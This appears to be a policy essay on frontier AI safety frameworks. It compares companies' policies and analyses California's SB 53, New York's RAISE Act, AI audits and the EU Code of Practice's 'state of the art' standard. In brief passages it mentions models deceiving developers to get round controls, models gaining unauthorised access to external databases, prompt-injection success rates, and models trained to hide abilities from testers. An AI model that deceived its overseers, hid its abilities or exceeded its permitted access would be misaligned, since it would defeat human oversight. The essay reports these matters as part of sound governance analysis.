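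The Seoul commitments of May 2024 added a political reason to have a safety framework. The sixteen original signatories, and the four that joined later, promised to publish frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within set limits. Each company could choose its own limits, which probably made the commitments easier to sign.

Companies kept the promise unevenly. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of the published policies, twelve companies had one by December 2025. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published a policy. Companies' record on their 2023 promises was similarly uneven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average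 was only a little over half. The scores measure what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept its commitments without disclosing it would have scored badly.

METR's comparison lists nine elements that recur in the twelve policies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven include trying to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it.

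Policies that share an element may still differ in substance. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons in version 2.2 of its policy was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such a weapon and use it. OpenAI's threshold is a model that gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because a developer that compared each new model with whatever was already on the market could find each increase in help small, even if the total increase was large. Cohere's policy mostly concerns other matters, such as malicious software and discriminatory outputs.

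By METR's count, eight companies have written down conditions for halting development, so a ninth can hardly claim that doing so is impossible. The count does not show whether the conditions are any good.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies' frameworks. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave the reasoning and supporting passages for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

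They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54 per cent, three times the median score.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades. All twelve policies contain something that METR counts as accountability, but that count doesn't show that seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, or that the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

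Most frameworks scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many also leave important decisions open by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for actions as serious as pausing development, so outsiders can't predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

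The percentages depend on the criteria, which came from an earlier paper led by one of the study's authors. The graders had to use judgement, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company acted on it. A careful company that wrote little down would score badly. The study is therefore a structured expert opinion about documents. It shows that the typical framework falls well short of what competitors have already promised. This is a stronger finding than the low scores because it does not assume that an AI company should resemble an airline.

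There is less evidence about what developers actually do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. This is how a framework should work, although the companies might have done the same without one. But the update also reported that safeguards often failed in developers' own tests of prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

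### What California's law requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models. According to Lawfare, it would have required outside audits. Newsom then convened a group of experts to recommend an alternative, and Scott Wiener, the senator behind the vetoed bill, based its successor, SB 53, on their advice. One version of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

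The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must have a safety framework.

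The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

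A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company.

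The act doesn't define the last of these. Since it lists national and international standards separately, the term presumably means something less formal. It could mean the advice of the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for its member companies. It could also mean whatever most published frameworks have in common, in which case METR's table would be a rough guide, though the act doesn't indicate how many companies make a consensus. The expert surveys fit less well, because about half the respondents in 2023 worked outside the industry.

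The legislature identified only one best practice, the creation, use and publication of frameworks. In its findings, it said that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" this as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It used the term to mean something that leading companies do. If this practice were read into the list of ten subjects, a developer would have to describe in its framework how it approaches having a framework.

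On its plain wording, the act requires a developer only to describe how it approaches best practices, not to follow them. A developer could write that it had considered a practice and rejected it. The word "incorporating" does suggest that the developer should incorporate something, and courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. But the purpose the California Legislature declared was "to create more transparency", and a developer that openly rejects a practice is being transparent. Under a separate provision on the reports that accompany new models, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practices in what they disclose. It would be odd if the legislature had made best practice compulsory elsewhere by asking for a description.

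The description becomes binding once the developer publishes it, because the developer must comply with its own framework. A company that writes "we will have an outside laboratory test every new model for biological risks" gives itself a legal duty that a competitor with a vaguer framework does not have. The penalty is up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the breach, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

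This gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove specific promises from its framework. The act also requires companies to publish their frameworks, which discourages vagueness because customers, journalists and researchers can compare the frameworks and embarrass a company that promises nothing specific. Which incentive is stronger will probably depend on whether anyone reads the frameworks closely.

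Under SB 53, a developer's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so compliance does not make the developer immune from negligence suits. An injured person could also try to use a developer's failure to keep a promise in its framework as evidence of carelessness.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards, drawing on the best practices that emerge from companies' commitments, and hold companies to minimum safety measures. SB 53 doesn't task any agency with deciding which practices have become best. The Department of Technology recommends updates each year, but only to the definitions that determine which companies and models the act covers.

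### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the strategy behind SB 53 as a response to what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies also have much of the expertise needed to choose between measures. The law therefore lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence for what they have done, and relies on public bodies to check their claims. This strategy does not depend on the companies' frameworks being good, since legislators can use what they learn to write better laws later.

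This argument is a better reason to bind an unwilling developer than the claim that frameworks are best practice. A company can answer that claim by saying its own methods are better. It can't so easily object to telling the public what those methods are, because disclosure is a small burden and is useful whether the methods are good or bad. But the argument supports only a duty to disclose, and it works only if someone actually verifies what developers disclose.

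SB 53 provides fairly little verification. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The act forbids materially false statements, except those made reasonably and in good faith. It also protects employees who manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a breach. If a company redacts a document, it must keep the full version for five years. The act itself gives no agency a right to inspect a model or run its own tests, so most of the evidence will be what developers choose to report about tests they selected.

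Incident reports could be a useful check, but the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues mention that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. A developer would not have to report such an intrusion unless it met one of these conditions. Near misses are the main source of information about rare disasters, but the law does not require developers to report most near misses.

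Singer and colleagues accept that California should go further than SB 53. They want the state to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their report discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which has to run the system. These ties are hardly surprising, since people who understand frontier AI move between these employers, but they are a reason to want checks by people who don't have them.

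### When a leading company changes its policy

Anthropic's policy had been the first and had scored highest. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The new version drops the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

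Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the less careful companies will set the pace of development, and the world may be no safer. On this view, promising to stop even if others did not was a mistake from the start, and saying so is more honest than leaving in place a promise the company would break under pressure. The argument has some force, because a pause by one company delays the danger only from its own models.

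The objection is that the old pledge mattered most in the circumstances that now release the company from it. A developer with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing, but one in a close race is most tempted to skimp on safety, and the new condition allows it to continue. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025, before this change, that when companies measure risk against their competitors, standards can weaken across the industry. Each company can truthfully say that its competitors are doing the same. Transformer (February 2026) titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

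If a law required developers to follow industry-consensus best practices, a court might have to decide whether pausing was one. In December 2025 it could have noted that eight of twelve policies, including Anthropic's, had conditions for halting development. After February the count might be seven, or still eight if Anthropic's conditional promise is enough. Nothing in the meantime had shown that pausing works less well. A duty that follows consensus can therefore shrink because a company's commercial position has changed, and the companies under the duty set that consensus through their own conduct.

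A change of consensus is sometimes a good reason to change a duty, as when experience shows that a practice is useless. But Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier commitments had weakened without clear justification, and noted that outsiders can't easily distinguish adaptation from backsliding unless companies explain their revisions. SB 53 addresses this by requiring a large developer that materially changes the framework it publishes under the act to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, no one has to find that justification adequate, and a company could keep its strongest commitments in a separate voluntary policy that the act does not cover.

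A legislature that wanted companies to pause would have to require it in the statute, or adopt a dated document whose contents companies could not change. It would then need its own reasons for thinking that the benefits of pausing outweigh the drawbacks. Experts in the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues gave pausing only moderate support. A statutory duty would answer part of Anthropic's argument, because it would also bind Anthropic's competitors in that jurisdiction.

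### New York, Illinois and the arrival of audits

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was more demanding than SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation described the bill as requiring reasonable safety protocols and safeguards, and prohibiting companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Duties of this kind apply to a company's conduct, regardless of what its framework contains.

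New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures among the act's main duties, and notes that the final version omits outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowers the fines. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

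New York did add a supervisor. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce some of its provisions against large developers, alongside the Attorney General. Large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight. An office with staff and a budget can develop the expertise to tell a serious framework from an empty one, which an Attorney General who sues occasionally may never acquire.

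The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's law, SB 315, with those of California and New York as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. California's governor had vetoed this kind of requirement, and New York's negotiators had removed it.

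California returned to audits in 2026 with a different approach. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independently auditing whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry should not "grade its own homework". This is a normative argument about conflicts of interest, and it holds even if no study has yet shown that audits make AI models safer.

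If passing an audit gave a developer a defence against liability, the auditor's criteria would in practice decide how much care the developer owed to people it might injure. That would be hard to justify while the criteria remain unsettled. Letting courts treat an audit report as one piece of evidence among others would carry less risk, because a judge could still find that the auditor had required too little.

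### What an auditor can check

An audit compares conduct with criteria that someone has to supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and judge its systems and practices against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Each of these three sets of criteria has a different weakness.

A company's own policy is the easiest standard to audit against if it is specific, but an auditor can hardly check a promise to take further measures "as appropriate". A company with a demanding policy may fail its audit while one whose policy requires little passes, so a reader who sees only the verdicts will misjudge which company is safer.

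A regulation that refers back to the company's policy has the same problem. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 could confirm that a framework covers all ten subjects and that the company follows it. For industry-consensus best practices, the auditor could confirm that the framework has a passage about them. The act leaves open whether the company should have adopted a particular practice.

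An auditor who has to judge a company against an undefined best practice must first decide what it is, and so gains much of the power that the legislature declined to use. Different auditors may decide differently, and companies that pay for their own audits will have an interest in choosing a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry, and would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, under standards that the government approves. This body could settle the criteria in public, but it would then be setting standards for the industry, and people would reasonably ask who gave it that authority.

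Their proposal also defines four levels of assurance, which describe how far an audit can be trusted. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Current audits reach this level at best, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the next level, the near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the organisation as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. A legislature that requires "an audit" without specifying how deep it must go may get the least thorough kind.

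The proposal draws on experience in other industries, and its contributors come from many institutions, several of which assess AI systems and might gain work from an audit requirement. It gives good reasons to distrust companies' reports when no outsider has checked them. There is not yet evidence that audits would catch dangerous failures in AI companies. Such evidence would have to include cases in which auditors found something the company had missed or concealed.

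In the meantime, an auditor can do useful work without declaring any practice best. The auditor's report could list the practices other developers have adopted, state which of them the company has adopted, and give the company's reasons for omitting the rest. Readers would learn more from this than from a pass mark. The best commitments in the study by Stelling and colleagues would make a reasonable starting list, since at least one competitor has already made each of them.

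### How specific the law should be

The drafters of SB 53 could have named the practices they wanted. *From Principles to Rules* offers a test for when a legislature should do so. The first step is to set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be, based on how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much firms need legal certainty, and how well firms' incentives match the public interest. The second is to decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail, based on who has the expertise and can revise the rules quickly, whose incentives are sound, and whether anyone can oversee that body.

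In 2024, the test favoured a fairly abstract duty for safety frameworks. Researchers understood many of the risks poorly, thresholds were new, there were no best practices for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and experts disagreed about which safeguards suited which capabilities. Companies knew more than legislators, regulators or standards bodies did. The paper therefore recommends that the law require a framework with certain components, and that regulators concentrate at first on overseeing what companies write.

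One of the test's questions is whether a firm's interests diverge from the public's. If they do, the firm has reason to do only the minimum under a loose duty, which counts against using one. The paper assumes that developers' interests do diverge. In place of detailed rules, it recommends close oversight and an urgent effort to build up regulators' expertise. A legislature that adopts the loose duty without the oversight has followed only the easier half of this recommendation. New York's new office seems closer to the full recommendation than California's arrangements under SB 53 alone.

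The same questions lead to a different answer for reporting, another of the nine practices the paper considers, and favour a precise rule. A legislature can require reports about a risk it doesn't yet understand well, because it will learn from them. It can easily specify the required conduct, which is to tell a named office about an incident by a stated deadline. Companies need to know when the reporting period starts, and they have an obvious motive not to disclose failures. Nobody has shown that California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours is the best period, but either is more useful than "promptly" because both a company and a regulator can tell whether the company has met it.

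The paper notes that specific rules often cover too much or too little. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers too little, because it includes the theft of a model only if death or injury results. It would be better to put the reporting duty and the deadline in the statute and let a regulator revise the list of reportable events as new kinds of failure appear.

The right level of detail can also increase or decrease over time. American nuclear regulators first set specific requirements for power plants, then moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents. The paper predicts that AI regulation will move the other way, from principles towards rules, as practices mature. California may have begun this shift. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on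 18 November the state published recommendations for legislation that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

Even in 2024, the paper argued that legislation could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments. California's SB 53 is less specific on one important point. The companies at Seoul promised to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks within their limits, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A developer that words its framework carefully can comply with both the framework and this requirement and still release a model whose safeguards it considers inadequate.

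## The EU Code of Practice: best practice and the state of the art

California's SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to keep the promises in its own framework. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties that do not depend on what a developer has promised, including testing that reflects the state of the art. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. It defines both "best practice" and "state of the art", but different people decide what is good enough under each definition.

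### What the Act requires and what signing the Code proves

The duties apply only to companies that place general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the European market, which the Act calls providers. Systemic risks are those that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the chairs who led the Code's drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

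Article 55 lists four duties. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces the first two. A provider must evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking the model to find its weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. Prighter's *General-purpose AI models* gives the other two. A provider must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

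The Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. If a provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

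Signing the Code is voluntary. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta declined, citing the effect on innovation in Europe, and that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither decision changed the company's obligations under Article 55. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Sources disagree about how far following the Code proves compliance with the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) states that following the Code gives a provider a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The Act's text does not support this. Article 55(2) (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets providers rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but it gives the presumption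 only to providers that follow harmonised standards. These are European technical standards written at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies only to the duties they cover. Samwald and colleagues likewise write in the Code's first objective that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

A provider that follows the Code therefore has good evidence in its favour, but the Commission may still find a breach. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the member states' AI Board both approved the Code. That approval would make it hard in practice for the Commission to punish conduct that the Code plainly allows. Following the Code protects a provider least where the Code demands the state of the art, because the dispute is then about whether the provider followed the Code at all.

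No provider can yet get the stronger protection, because it requires a harmonised standard for general-purpose models and none exists. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most harmonised standards for AI. The Commission's 2023 request to them covered high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and it is unclear whether it has since requested standards for general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* treats those standards as still to come.

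Such a standard would supply the detail that Article 55 assumes when it refers to "standardised protocols". *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes a workable scheme in which standards define the test methods, providers document where their test data came from, and a rule fixed in advance determines when a changed model needs retesting.

### Who wrote the Code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, organised the drafting but had outside experts write the text. The safety chapter names nine chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Markus Anderljung, one of the researchers behind the 2023 survey of expert opinion.

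Counts of the other participants vary. Partnership on AI reports nearly 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics, civil society organisations and representatives of member states. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports more than 1,400, and adds that the final text appeared two months late because stakeholders disagreed on substance.

Three public drafts preceded the final version of 10 July 2025. The first, which the European Commission published in November 2024, consisted of measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators. In the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding essential details. The chairs had received three rounds of feedback for the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and they listed "industry best practice"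 among the things that informed them.

The final safety chapter has no performance indicators. It has ten commitments, compared with sixteen in the draft that *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* examined, though the shorter list may simply combine duties. That study searched the published policies and model documentation of more than a dozen companies for precedents, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's measures. Most of the measures were therefore familiar, at least on paper, to several of the firms that would have to follow them, which supports the case that they are feasible.

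### Two definitions

The Code's glossary defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce those risks at a given time. The definition gives no role to researchers, regulators or the public. It depends on what providers think, so a method they all considered best would count even if they found it too expensive to use. The glossary does not say how many providers must agree, so it is unclear whether a method accepted by seven out of ten would qualify.

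The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This definition does not mention providers and lists research first.

The last four words cause a problem if read literally. If every provider came to accept the most advanced method, it would become best practice, and nothing would go beyond it. A duty to use the state of the art would then require a method that does not exist. The sensible reading is that using the best known method satisfies the duty, no matter who accepts it. The Code's recitals support this reading, since they call for interpreting its terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

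Many of the Code's measures mention neither best practice nor the state of the art and instead require something "appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the provider uses best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

| Level the Code demands | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| State of the art | The safety framework; model evaluations and the techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities; modelling and estimating risk; testing whether safeguards work; benchmarks used to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one |
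| Appropriate | Scenarios of how harm could happen; monitoring after release; danger levels and safety margins; safeguards against misuse; protection against theft |
| Best practice by itself | Nothing |

In the Code, best practice counts only as one way to do what is appropriate, and following it does not by itself satisfy any measure. Even then, according to a recital, appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

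The table also shows that the Code requires a provider to estimate risk with the best methods available, but gives it more freedom in choosing safeguards. This makes some sense, because a provider that underestimates a danger will unknowingly choose safeguards that are too weak. Unlike SB 53, the Code also limits this freedom by allowing a provider to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the provider writes the criteria for acceptable risk, and must justify them to the AI Office.

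Some of the detail is exact enough to audit. Evaluators must get adequate time, and the Code gives 20 business days as suitable in most cases. The report to the AI Office must explain how testers scored each evaluation and drew out the model's abilities, and must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These disclosures would have exposed the kind of scoring choice that gave METR three very different time horizons for one model. For protection against theft, the Code names a step for each objective, such as encryption of at least 256 bits, but a provider may meet the objective in another way.

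The Code's copyright chapter uses "state of the art" differently from its safety chapter. The copyright chapter covers the signals that rightsholders use to keep their work out of training data. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories must respect state-of-the-art protocols that are technically implementable and "widely adopted" by rightsholders. In the safety chapter, by contrast, a method can be state of the art before anyone has adopted it. Wide adoption matters more for signals because websites need one that everyone recognises, whereas an evaluation can work well even if only one company runs it.

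### The German scheme and the Kalkar decision

German technology law has distinguished levels like these for decades. Nolte uses the German names for three of them in *Rechtliche Anforderungen an die technische Sicherheit von Kernanlagen*, a study of nuclear safety law. The best-known explanation of the scheme is in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

The case concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued to have its licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court thought this requirement was too vague for such a dangerous technology and held that parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The Constitutional Court disagreed, and in its decision it compared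 the ways a statute can keep pace with technology.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*) | The majority of practising engineers | Lags behind new technology |
| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | Engineers at the leading edge, whose methods need no general recognition | Harder for authorities and courts to establish |
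| State of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*) | Scientists, with the authority judging between them | Demands constant reassessment as knowledge changes |

At the first level, an official has little more to do than find out what most practitioners think. At the second, the official has to look into disputes between practitioners and decide who is right. At the third, the newest scientific findings count even if engineers have not yet turned them into working equipment. Under the judgment, if science shows that a precaution is necessary and nobody can yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence. Each step up shifts some authority from people who use a technique to people who study its dangers.

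The Code's "best practice" resembles the first level, but there is less reason to trust it. Practising engineers are a large profession, and many of them have no stake in the plant under discussion. In AI, the providers decide what counts as best practice, and they are a handful of rival companies judging their own methods. The Code's "state of the art" has the same name as the second level, but it also refers to research, which brings it closer to the third.

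The German Federal Constitutional Court accepted an open-ended safety standard for nuclear power, and its reasons also apply to AI. The Court reasoned that fixed rules, even if someone could write them, would hold back both the technology and better safety measures, so people must tolerate some legal uncertainty where the alternative is an impractical rule or none. Under the ruling, parliament had to make the basic decision to allow nuclear power. The executive then decided how much remaining risk was acceptable, and the worse a possible accident was, the less likely it had to be. The executive could also adjust safety measures faster than parliament could.

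Later courts gave the executive considerable discretion. In a 1985 ruling on the Wyhl power station, the Federal Administrative Court cited Kalkar and held that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own. This account comes from a summary quoted in *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a court filing published by the anti-nuclear physicians' group IPPNW.

The AI Act can borrow only so much from Kalkar, because the reactor needed a licence and an AI provider does not. Before running the plant, the reactor's operator would learn whether the authority thought its precautions were sufficient. An AI provider sends its report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, decides for itself whether its methods are state of the art, and may find out that it was wrong when the Commission opens a case.

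### How to decide what is state of the art

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies who identifies the forefront of research, or how. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) offers an answer. This policy memo comes from The Future Society, a non-profit, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Marta Ziosi, one of its seventeen authors, was also a vice-chair for the Code, but her role does not make the memo an official interpretation.

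The memo's main argument starts from the phrase "goes beyond best practice". If best practice is what providers accept, the state of the art must rest on something other than their acceptance. Eder and colleagues base it on the wider community of experts, which includes academics, civil society and independent specialists as well as providers. Anyone can advance the state of the art if their claim to have done so stands up to peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of expert judgement.

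A measure would then have to meet three criteria, which the memo bases on EU legal precedent:

- Availability: providers must be able to adopt the measure now. Its inventor may keep some details back if publishing them would be dangerous or would spoil the method.
- Proportionality: the measure should offer the best protection for its burden. Where a risk is high or uncertain, precaution justifies a more demanding measure at greater cost.
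- Verifiability: people other than providers must be able to check the claims, which requires clear documentation and, for experiments, results that others can reproduce.

The first criterion keeps the standard below the top German level, because a provider would never have to wait for a precaution that does not exist yet. The second fits the Code's current approach, which has providers run light, often automated tests throughout development and more thorough ones if the results warrant them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) also connects this approach with proportionality.

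The proposed process has three steps. The first is to monitor for gaps, such as a new risk that existing tests miss. Researchers, companies or anyone else then develop measures to fill a gap and send the evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office decides whether a measure meets the criteria and announces the result. Where necessary, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts established under the Act, helps with the decision.

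The Future Society also recommends that the AI Office keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. A taskforce of signatories can already pass this information to providers, but a register would also reach researchers and evaluators outside the taskforce. Its other recommendations include guidance on how to judge a measure's effectiveness and a secure channel for submitting evidence.

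The memo was written by members of the community whose influence it would increase, and it defines that community only loosely. Still, its reading fits the Code's wording better than the alternative. If providers' acceptance decided both levels, the Code would not need separate definitions for them.

### A better test that no provider uses

Suppose a university group publishes a new test of whether a model can break into computer networks. To measure how well the test works, the researchers train a set of models to hide a total of ten dangerous abilities from testers. Providers' usual test costs €200,000 to run and finds five of the ten. The new test, which no provider has used, costs €1 million and finds eight.

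Under the definition of best practice, the old test remains best practice after the paper is published because providers still accept it, even though the paper shows that it misses half of the hidden abilities. The new test becomes best practice only when providers accept it as the best, and they have reason to delay, because accepting it would make it harder for each of them to defend using the cheaper test. If one careful company switched early, the old test would still be best practice unless the company's rivals agreed that the new one was better.

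Under the definition of the state of the art, the new test arguably qualifies as soon as it appears, since it comes from research and goes beyond what providers accept. But the paper might be wrong, for example because the researchers hid the abilities in a way that happens to suit their own test. Under the memo's approach, a second group would first have to reproduce the result.

Suppose the test finds seven of ten abilities, which is close enough. It is available, because it uses ordinary computers and public software, and the researchers have published their code, so others can verify their claims. Proportionality is harder to judge. A test that cost €1 million and found only five abilities would not be proportionate, because providers can get the same result for less. But the new test costs five times as much as the old one and finds more, so we cannot rank the two on proportionality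 alone. Precaution is a reason to prefer the more expensive test for a model near the forefront, where a missed ability could lead to an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

If the AI Office agrees and adds the test to its register, a signatory about to release a new model can no longer rely on the old test alone, because the Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. The signatory does not have to use the university's test, however, because a recital allows for innovation where a provider can show equal or better safety by more efficient means. A company could therefore use its own test if it finds eight of ten for €500,000.

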